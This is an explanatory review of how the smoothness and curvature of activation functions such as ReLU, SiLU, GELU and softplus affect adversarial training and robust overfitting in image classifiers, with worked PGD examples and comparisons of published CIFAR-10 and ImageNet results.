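# How the shape of activation functions affects adversarial training

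## Adversarial training, activation functions and how their curvature is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. In ordinary training, an algorithm measures the network's error on a labelled picture and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. In adversarial training, the algorithm first alters the picture, within a fixed limit, to make the error as large as it can, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture.

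An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. Without one, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The best-known is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner. Researchers have proposed many smoother replacements, mostly for ordinary training. Since 2020 they have also debated whether a replacement makes an adversarially trained network more robust, and if so, why. Some attribute the improvement to the lack of a corner, some to a gentle bend, some to a moderately sharp bend, and some to how the function handles negative inputs. Others think the training recipe determines the outcome.

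### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. By changing every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, the attacker can raise the sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so even tiny changes can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from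 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The condition under the maximum is the l-infinity budget, which limits the change in each pixel to at most ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training against it. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can make the network's answer much worse.

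Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that approximate solutions suffice in practice. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima, all with similar loss. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not find much worse perturbations. Their adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of test images correctly when they were clean and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture under ordinary training classified 95.2% of the clean images correctly. In 2020, a replication reached 56.8% against a 10-step attack, for a reason unrelated to activations, discussed below.

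### A step of projected gradient descent

The usual method for the inner step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss rather than descending it, but the name has stuck.) One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply it rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same amount η. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. PGD-k takes k such steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget.

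In this example, a classifier takes three pixels and computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.1. It picks the correct class when the score is positive, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). The attack starts from the clean image, with ε = 0.10 and η = 0.04.

| | Pixels | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| After step 1 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.56) | 0.06 | 0.664 |
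| After step 2 | (0.42, 0.48, 0.52) | −0.18 | 0.787 |
| After step 3, with projection | (0.40, 0.50, 0.50) | −0.30 | 0.854 |

Each step lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, because these changes increase the loss. The second step changes the classification. The third step would move each pixel 0.12 from its original value, but the projection reduces this distance to 0.10.

A single step of size 0.10 would have reached the same point, because the gradient of a linear score points the same way everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and noted that it is exact for logistic regression. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so attackers take several small steps. The activation function partly determines how abruptly the direction changes.

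### What the experiments measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be stated because robust accuracy only measures how often that attack failed, and a better attack would give the same or a lower figure.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed poor robustness evaluations partly to the PGD attack's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack stalls, although the network may be no more robust. This is one form of gradient masking, in which useless gradients make a network look robust.

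Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so that nobody has to tune them for each new defence:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
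- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and instead tries up to 5,000 altered images.

The second attack uses a different loss, which in its basic form divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone no longer stalls the attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test, not a definitive one. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) still uses it to evaluate networks. Robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack and PGD-20 are not comparable,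 even at the same ε.

The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. It is often large. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 that ended with robust accuracy of 82.46% on training images and 49.25% on test images, a gap of 33 points. A smaller gap can come from lower accuracy on the training images as well as from higher accuracy on the test images, so it is not always an improvement.

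Robust overfitting is the widening of this gap during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust test accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept falling. The same happened on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, continued training raised the robust error from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4/255. Ordinary networks rarely behave like this, so people commonly train them for as long as they can.

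The simplest remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer training method that had seemed a clear advance. The choice of stopping point alone can change robust error by eight percentage points, more than many proposed improvements do. This matters when comparing activation functions, because one that only delays the decline in robustness will beat ReLU at the last epoch (a full pass through the training data) but may do no better at the best one.

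### Eight activation functions

ReLU is max(0, x), so its slope is zero for negative inputs. A unit whose input is negative on every image receives no weight updates and may never recover. This "dying ReLU" problem prompted several of the alternatives. LeakyReLU has a small slope on the negative side, for instance 0.01, but keeps ReLU's corner at zero. ELU replaces the flat part with an exponential curve that levels off at −1. The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) presents this gentler transition as a way to mitigate the same problem.

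Softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU that is positive everywhere. SiLU multiplies x by the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. It is also called Swish, often with an adjustable parameter inside s. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives it as the average output of a unit that randomly passes on or drops its input, with larger inputs more likely to be passed on. Mish, from *Mish* (Misra, 2019), multiplies x by tanh(softplus(x)). SiLU, GELU and Mish dip slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, to minimums of about −0.28, −0.17 and −0.31 respectively, then return towards zero as the input becomes more negative.

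Unlike the other activation functions discussed here, LiSHT, x·tanh(x), is symmetric about zero, so inputs of −3 and 3 give the same output. It resembles a rounded absolute value much more than a rounded ReLU.

### Maximum curvature

Most of the debate relies on max |σ''|, the largest absolute value of the second derivative, as its measure of curvature. The first derivative σ' is the slope of the activation, and the second is the rate at which that slope changes. Differentiating each function twice gives the following, where φ is the standard normal density and t stands for tanh(softplus(x)).

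| Activation | σ(x) | σ''(x) | Maximum curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^x)$ | $s(1-s)$ | 0.25, at x = 0 |
| SiLU | $x\,s(x)$ | $s(1-s)\,[2+x(1-2s)]$ | 0.5, at x = 0 |
| Mish | $x\tanh(\log(1+e^x))$ | $2t'+x\,t''$ | about 0.64, near x = −0.09 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\varphi(x)\,(2-x^2)$ | about 0.80, at x = 0 |
| ELU | $x$ if x > 0, otherwise $e^x-1$ | $e^x$ if x < 0, 0 if x > 0 | 1, approached from below zero |
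| LiSHT | $x\tanh(x)$ | $2\,\mathrm{sech}^2(x)\,(1-x\tanh x)$ | 2, at x = 0 |
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 except at the corner | infinite, by convention |

ELU's second derivative approaches its listed value of 1 as x rises to zero but never reaches it, then drops straight to 0. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that GELU has curvature at all points. This is true except at x = ±√2, where the second derivative is zero and the bend changes direction.

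Rescaling any of these activations from σ(x) to σ(αx)/α keeps its shape but multiplies its maximum curvature by α, because the second derivative becomes ασ''(αx). Softplus becomes (1/α)log(1 + exp(αx)), with maximum curvature α/4, and SiLU becomes x·s(αx), with maximum curvature α/2. Yu and colleagues use both families and obtain the same two values. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest x·s(1.702x) as a faster approximation to GELU. The two functions look nearly identical, but the approximation's maximum curvature is 0.851, which is 7% higher than GELU's 0.798.

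Both families approach ReLU as α increases. A softplus with α = 20 has a maximum curvature of 5, ten times that of SiLU, but stays within 0.035 of ReLU. Activation functions described as having high curvature in this literature are therefore often close to ReLU.

The word "curvature" is also a little loose here, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In geometry, the curvature of a graph is |σ''| divided by (1 + σ'²) to the power 3/2, so the same σ'' gives less curvature where the graph is steeper. Singla and colleagues take the maximum of σ'' without the absolute value, but this makes no difference for the six smooth functions in the table, because the value of σ'' that is largest in magnitude is positive for each of them.

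LeakyReLU has a corner, so its maximum curvature is infinite, like ReLU's. Singla and colleagues instead assign it an "approximate" curvature, the difference between its slopes on the two sides, which is 0.99 when the slope for negative inputs is 0.01 and shrinks as that slope grows. This number is the total change in slope, whereas the table lists the fastest rate of change, so the two should not be compared. SiLU, for example, has a maximum curvature of 0.5, but its slope goes from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right, a total change of 1.

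### Three properties that usually change together

Singla and colleagues, like most others in this debate, call an activation smooth if its slope is continuous everywhere. Smoothness, maximum curvature and the response to negative inputs are separate properties, but replacing ReLU with SiLU changes all three at once, so a result from that swap alone cannot show which one mattered. The response to negative inputs consists of the unit's output and its slope, which multiplies the gradient during backpropagation. The last two columns below give both at an input of −1.

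| Activation | Smooth? | Maximum curvature | σ(−1) | σ'(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU (0.01) | no | infinite | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Softplus | yes | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| SiLU | yes | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| Mish | yes | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| GELU | yes | 0.80 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| ELU | yes | 1 | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| LiSHT | yes | 2 | 0.76 | −1.18 |

Comparing certain functions helps separate the effects of smoothness, curvature and behavior on negative inputs. Softplus with α = 1,000 is perfectly smooth, but its maximum curvature is 250 and its output is within 0.0007 of ReLU's. If smoothness alone helped, this function should help as much as ordinary softplus. ReLU and LeakyReLU both have a corner at zero and differ only for negative inputs. LiSHT has the highest maximum curvature of the smooth functions apart from high-α softplus, but it is a poor test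 of curvature alone because, unlike the others, it also gives large positive outputs for large negative inputs.

### Where the slope enters training

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where W₁ and w₂ hold the weights of the two layers. The attack needs the gradient with respect to the image, and the weight update needs the gradient with respect to W₁. By the chain rule these are

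$$\nabla_x L = L'(f)\; W_1^{\top}\left[w_2 \odot \sigma'(W_1 x)\right]$$

$$\nabla_{W_1} L = L'(f)\,\left[w_2 \odot \sigma'(W_1 \hat{x})\right]\hat{x}^{\top}$$

where x̂ is the perturbed image that the attack returned and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The bracket has the same form in both lines, so the activation's slope enters the inner step and the outer step alike. It does not enter them in the same way. An l-infinity attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a change in σ' alters a PGD step only if it flips a sign or wipes out a gradient entirely. The weight update uses the full magnitude.

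The activation function's second derivative determines how steady these gradients are. If a small perturbation moves a unit's activation input from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope goes from 0 to 1 with ReLU, from 0.49 to 0.51 with SiLU, and from 0.31 to 0.69 with a softplus of maximum curvature 10. Far from zero, however, ReLU's slope does not change, so its gradients are steadier than SiLU's.

ReLU's corner also creates a small theoretical difficulty for the outer step. Training computes the weight gradient at x̂ as if the perturbation were fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and x̂ is a true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, but report that the training loss still falls steadily.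 A smooth activation helps meet the differentiability condition, but x̂ is still only an approximate maximiser.

Differentiating again with respect to the image gives the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. For the same small network, Singla and colleagues write it as W₁ᵀ diag(σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁. The Hessian depends on σ'' at the activation inputs that actually occur, so the maximum of σ'' over all possible inputs gives only an upper bound. In most of the networks in these experiments, batch normalisation strongly affects where the activation inputs fall. For each channel, this layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that activation inputs tend to follow a normal distribution, especially after such a layer. With a gain of 1 and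 a bias of 0, about two thirds of them would lie between −1 and 1, where the smooth functions bend most. A larger gain spreads them out, and the bias shifts them to one side.

Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero during training. Rice and colleagues note that proper weight decay excludes the bias terms and the batch normalisation parameters. Applying it to these parameters also shrinks the batch normalisation gain, which narrows the range of inputs the activation function receives.

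## The view that smoothness helps because it gives better gradients

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the weakness of adversarially trained networks to ReLU's corner. They argued that the jump in slope there makes gradients worse. Ordinary training uses gradients only to update the weights, but adversarial training also uses them in the inner step, which generates the adversarial examples. The corner should therefore make those examples weaker and also make the network learn less from them. They proposed replacing ReLU with a smooth function and changing nothing else.

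*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives this intuition a mathematical form. For a smooth network, the paper assumes that moving the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the weight gradient by at most a constant times the distance moved. For a ReLU network it has to add a second constant:

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_2)\| \le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + C$$

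The term C does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can move a unit's input across the corner in its activation function. The paper concludes that non-smooth activations make the loss landscape of adversarial training "more craggy". But the inequality is only an upper limit, and a looser limit permits a rougher landscape without proving that training encounters one. Oddly, the inequality also needs C for ReLU but not for a softplus with α = 1,000, which is almost identical.

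The evidence for this view is experimental. Replacing one activation function with another changes several properties at once, so Xie and colleagues needed a test that changed the gradients without changing the function the network computes.

### Smoothing the gradient but not the network

A network's forward pass turns an image into class scores. Its backward pass computes gradients by working back through the layers, multiplying by the slope of each unit's activation function. The two passes can use different activation functions. Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, replaced its slope with that of a softplus with α = 10. That slope is the sigmoid s(10x), which rises continuously from 0.27 at x = −0.1 to 0.73 at x = 0.1.

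The experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack (PGD-1) and tested with PGD-200, both at a budget of 4/255. The inner and outer steps have separate backward passes, so either one could be smoothed alone.

| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
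| Inner step only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Outer step only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

This is the best evidence for the gradient account. All four networks use ReLU when they classify an image, so the gains cannot come from negative outputs or from a more flexible function. The two separate gains, 1.5 and 2.8 points, also add up to 4.3, which is close to the combined gain of 3.9.

A substitute slope can work better than the true one because the attack takes a step of finite size. The gradient that ReLU supplies is correct for a ReLU network almost everywhere, but it describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the image. The substitute, s(10x), reflects ReLU's slope over a small range around x. It is exactly the average of that slope when x is shifted by random noise drawn from a logistic distribution of scale 0.1.

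A made-up case with one pixel shows how this can help the attack. Let δ be the change to the pixel, with a limit of 0.1 either way, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-\delta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3\delta-0.03)$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 0.50. The second unit's activation input is −0.03, just below its corner, so its ReLU slope is zero and it adds nothing to the gradient. The gradient is −1, so the attack moves to δ = −0.1, where the loss is 0.60. With the softplus slope, the first unit contributes −0.99 and the second contributes 3 × 0.43, or 1.28. The total is positive, so the attack moves to δ = 0.1, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 0.67. Further ReLU steps would leave the attack at −0.1, because the second unit's slope is also zero there. A random starting point, uniform within the budget, would fall on the side of the corner where the second unit is active 45% of the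 time.

Similarly, in the outer step, a unit just below its corner on a perturbed image contributes nothing to the update of its incoming weights, even if a slight change to those weights would switch it on and raise the loss. With a smooth slope, the unit contributes to the update before it switches on.

The results in the table do not quite match the argument behind the experiment. Xie and colleagues began from the fact that adversarial training also uses gradients in an inner step, which ordinary training lacks, but smoothing the outer step helped nearly twice as much. Later summaries tend to omit this. Yu and colleagues, for instance, describe the 2020 explanation as better gradient propagation while generating adversarial examples, which covers only the smaller gain. Explaining the larger gain requires a further reason why poor weight gradients would hurt adversarial training more than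 they hurt ordinary training, where ReLU has worked well for years. One possible reason is that adversarial training places its images where the loss is steep and changes quickly, but the experiment does not test this.

The backward-pass experiment has another possible explanation. The softplus slope is continuous, but it is also positive for negative inputs, so it sends gradient through units that ReLU has switched off. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) also replaces ReLU's slope in the backward pass, but in ordinary training, and credits the change with reviving dead units. It favours the slope of B-SiLU, a shifted variant of SiLU. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a VGG-16 network reached 48.73% accuracy with B-SiLU in both passes and 64.47% with ReLU forward and B-SiLU's slope backward. With plain ReLU, many units in two late layers never fired on any image,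 whereas with the substitute slope the units in those layers fired at moderate rates.

Continuity of the slope does not explain which substitutes worked in that study. SELU, a scaled relative of ELU, has a slope that jumps from about 1.76 to 1.05 at zero, and it gave reliable gains. LeakyReLU's slope gave no gain; on ResNet-18, accuracy went from 43.67% to 43.41%. The substitutes that helped most pass a substantial gradient to clearly negative inputs (B-SiLU's slope at −1 is 0.40), whereas LeakyReLU's slope there is usually about 0.01. The gains also depended on the setting. These networks trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images). Conv2NeXt, a more modern network, scored 83.85% with plain ReLU and 83.87% with the B-SiLU slope.

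I doubt revived units explain much of the ImageNet result.

 

The slope of the softplus that Xie and colleagues used falls to 0.00005 at an input of −1, so the only inactive units it could have given a meaningful gradient were those already close to switching on.

### Whether extra computation does the same job

Xie and colleagues tested whether computing more gradients could compensate for ReLU's poor ones, trying this for each step in turn. Training the ReLU network with two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, less than half the gain from using the smooth slope in the inner step, which required no extra computation. Training for twice as long lowered the training loss and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. They concluded that longer training cannot make up for ReLU's gradients.

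The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because robust overfitting could cause the same drop whatever the quality of the gradients. A smooth activation might score higher at the end of training because it overfits less rather than because it optimises better. Singla and colleagues later found a similar regularising effect in LeakyReLU, which is not smooth.

### Replacing ReLU in both passes

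Using the same softplus in both passes gave a robust accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 36.9% when only the slope in the backward pass changed. About two thirds of softplus's 5.7-point gain over ReLU therefore appeared without any change to the forward pass. SiLU reached 42.3% and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points over ReLU. Researchers had often described robustness as requiring lower clean accuracy or a larger network, so SiLU's 9.3-point gain over ReLU without either drew attention.

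Softplus with α = 10 and SiLU are both smooth but differ by 3.6 points, so whether a function is smooth cannot explain the difference between them. They also differ in maximum curvature (2.5 for this softplus, 0.5 for SiLU) and in their outputs for negative inputs, and either might matter.

Xie and colleagues addressed negative inputs with a function they designed for the purpose, SmoothReLU:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+\alpha x) & x \ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

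Like ReLU, SmoothReLU outputs zero for every negative input and passes no gradient there. For positive inputs its slope is αx/(1 + αx), which rises from zero towards 1 and so removes ReLU's corner at zero. SmoothReLU reached 40.3%, 7.3 points above ReLU. A large gain therefore doesn't require a response to negative inputs or a gradient through switched-off units. This further weakens the explanation that dead units account for the result of the backward-pass experiment.

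SmoothReLU is a less clean test of smoothness itself because the network learned α during training, starting from 400, and the function's shape depends heavily on the final value. At α = 400, SmoothReLU is within 0.015 of ReLU at x = 1 and has a maximum curvature of 400. At α = 1, its maximum curvature is 1 and it passes only half the gradient at x = 1. The 40.3% result could therefore come from rounding off a tiny part of ReLU's corner or from a much gentler curve.

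A second comparison keeps a parameter fixed and uses it to create a corner. ELU and its variant CELU are both equal to x for positive inputs. For negative inputs they are

$$\mathrm{ELU}(x)=\alpha\,(e^{x}-1), \qquad \mathrm{CELU}(x)=\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$$

ELU and CELU are the same function at α = 1. As α rises to 2, both level off at −2 instead of −1, but ELU's slope just below zero rises to 2 while CELU's stays at 1, so only ELU has a corner at zero. In the experiment, ELU's robust accuracy fell by about eight points, to roughly the level of ReLU, while CELU's barely changed.

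This is good evidence that something about a corner is harmful, since the functions share a parameter and have the same limits at both ends. But it does not completely isolate the effect of continuity, because raising α to 2 also halves CELU's maximum curvature, from 1 to 0.5, and makes ELU amplify gradients for slightly negative inputs, which neither ReLU nor CELU does.

Xie and colleagues then applied the method to EfficientNet-L1, a far larger network of a different design. With smooth activations, it reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, a record in 2020 that beat the best earlier defence by 9.5 and 11.6 points respectively. The result showed that the method works in large networks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation, because the networks also differed in size and design.

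### The ImageNet gain under stronger attacks

These ImageNet experiments leave room for doubt. They trained networks against a one-step attack, which depends entirely on the gradient at a single point and can fail through catastrophic overfitting, so smooth gradients might matter less with a better training attack. They also tested robustness only with PGD, which can overestimate it when gradients are masked.

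*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the second doubt. The team, which included Xie and Yuille from the earlier paper, again trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD-1 at 4/255, but also tested it with AutoAttack.

| Activation | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |

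GELU's advantage grew as the attack became stronger, from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 9.1 under AutoAttack. If the smooth network had merely been harder for PGD to attack, the advantage should have shrunk. The original comparison may even have overstated ReLU's robustness, because if ReLU's corner spoils gradients, it also hinders attackers who rely on them. Replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to close the gap with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size that uses GELU by default and scored 35.50% under AutoAttack.

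An independent test gave less uniform results. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 piece by piece towards ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. One change was a "patchified" first layer, which cuts the image into separate squares instead of overlapping ones. They first trained each version normally, then gave it 16 epochs of one-step adversarial training at 4/255. They tested each version on 1,000 images with the two gradient-based PGD variants from AutoAttack.

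| Network | ReLU | GELU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 29.6% | 1.5 |
| With patchified first layer | 27.4% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| With patchified first layer and wider depth-wise convolutions | 29.1% | 35.0% | 5.9 |

A depth-wise convolution filters each channel separately. With 1,000 images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain on the unmodified network is hard to distinguish from zero, while the other two gains are clearly larger. The gradient account doesn't obviously explain why the corner does so little damage after one first layer and so much after another.

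Xie and colleagues' prediction that ReLU is a particular handicap in adversarial training held in only one of these two networks, the one with the patchified first layer. There, switching from ReLU to GELU added 6.0 points after adversarial training and only 0.7 after ordinary training. In the unmodified ResNet-50, the switch raised clean accuracy after ordinary training from 70.9% to 72.6%, about as much as it raised robust accuracy after adversarial training.

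Croce and Hein also trained a GELU ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with two attack steps instead of one. It reached 36.7% robust accuracy, the same as the earlier GELU network from Bai and colleagues on those 1,000 images. They did not train a matching ReLU network for 100 epochs, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gap would have remained.

### The exceptions on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues also tried their method on CIFAR-10, this time evaluating it with AutoAttack. Softplus scored 2.3 points higher than ReLU, and GELU scored 0.7 points higher. SiLU, which had reached the 42.3% on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU, as did ELU.

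SiLU and ELU also had a higher training error than ReLU on this dataset. This fits the gradient account's claim that a network which optimises badly ends up less robust. But it contradicts the claim that a smooth slope makes optimisation easier, because SiLU and ELU have continuous slopes while ReLU has a corner. Smoothness is evidently not sufficient, and even where it helped, the gains were a fraction of those on ImageNet.

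A broader comparison on CIFAR-10 gives smoothness even less support, though its test was weak. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained a modified ResNet-18 with each of eleven activations, using seven-step PGD examples and noisy copies of the images. They tested every activation with both a fixed and a steadily declining learning rate. The figures below are robust accuracies for six of the eleven activations.

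| Activation | Smooth? | Fixed learning rate | Declining learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 67.96% | 50.67% |
| RReLU | no | 67.00% | 57.60% |
| Softplus | yes | 49.72% | 58.86% |
| CELU | yes | 42.02% | 57.64% |
| SiLU | yes | 38.85% | 45.45% |
| GELU | yes | 38.25% | 37.54% |

RReLU is a LeakyReLU that picks its negative slope at random during training, so it still has a corner at zero. It nearly matched the best function in both columns.

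The attack in this comparison was the one-step fast gradient sign method, which a network can resist while remaining vulnerable to several smaller steps. Dang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack's maximum perturbation of 8/255. The gaps of nearly 30 points between ReLU and GELU are far larger than any measured with AutoAttack in the other experiments, and they probably owe more to this test than to the activations. The change between the columns is harder to dismiss, because the attack was the same in both. When only the learning-rate schedule changed, ReLU lost 17 points and softplus gained 9, which reversed their order.

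## The view that low curvature helps by limiting overfitting

Xie and colleagues expected a smooth activation function to help a network learn more from its adversarial examples. In 2021, Singla and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that an activation function with low curvature regularises the network by keeping it from fitting its training images too closely, which limits robust overfitting. On this account, SiLU helps because its maximum curvature is only 0.5, and a function with a corner could help just as much if its slopes on the two sides were similar. Singla and colleagues trained against a ten-step attack, so the weakness of one-step training cannot explain their results.

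The case for this view consists of a short theoretical argument and a larger set of experiments. The argument links the activation function's second derivative to the curvature of the network's output, and that curvature to the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

### The input Hessian of a two-layer network

Take the network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x) again, with one hidden layer and a single output whose sign decides between two classes. Let zᵢ be the activation input of hidden unit i, and Wᵢⱼ the weight from pixel j to that unit. The slope of the output with respect to pixel j is

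$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i w_{2,i}\,\sigma'(z_i)\,W_{ij}$$

On the right-hand side, only σ'(zᵢ) depends on the image. Differentiating it with respect to pixel k gives σ''(zᵢ)Wᵢₖ, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}=\sum_i w_{2,i}\,\sigma''(z_i)\,W_{ij}W_{ik}$$

Collecting these entries for every pair of pixels gives the input Hessian:

$$\nabla_x^2 f = W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\right)W_1$$

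Each hidden unit bends the output along the direction of its own incoming weights, by an amount proportional to σ'' at its current activation input. The eigenvalues of the matrix measure the total bend along its principal directions. None of them can exceed, in absolute value,

$$\max|\sigma''|\;\cdot\;\max_i|w_{2,i}|\;\cdot\;\|W_1\|^2$$

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. For fixed weights, halving the activation function's maximum curvature halves this limit.

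But training changes the weights. The Swish function x·s(αx) equals SiLU(αx)/α, so a SiLU network of this kind can reproduce a Swish network with α = 10 by using incoming weights ten times as large and outgoing weights a tenth as large. A network whose activation function has low maximum curvature can therefore still compute a sharply curved function. The low curvature can only make training less likely to find such a function, for instance because weight decay discourages the larger weights.

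Outgoing weights can also be negative, so one unit can bend the output down where another bends it up, and the two partly cancel. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a sharper activation function gives a more curved network. Singla and colleagues checked this by measuring the largest eigenvalue on a batch of test images while they trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially with LiSHT, GELU, Mish and SiLU. Networks whose activation functions had higher maximum curvature had larger eigenvalues.

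In deeper networks, the slopes and weights of the other layers multiply each layer's contribution to the network's curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the network's curvature is at most the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Ordinary ResNets are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

### The smallest perturbation that fools the network

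The link from curvature to robustness comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They noticed that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss with respect to the image, and they also trained networks with a direct penalty on this curvature. To see why curvature might matter, they treated the loss near an image as a quadratic function and asked how far the image had to move before the network misclassified it. Singla and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the network's output instead of its loss.

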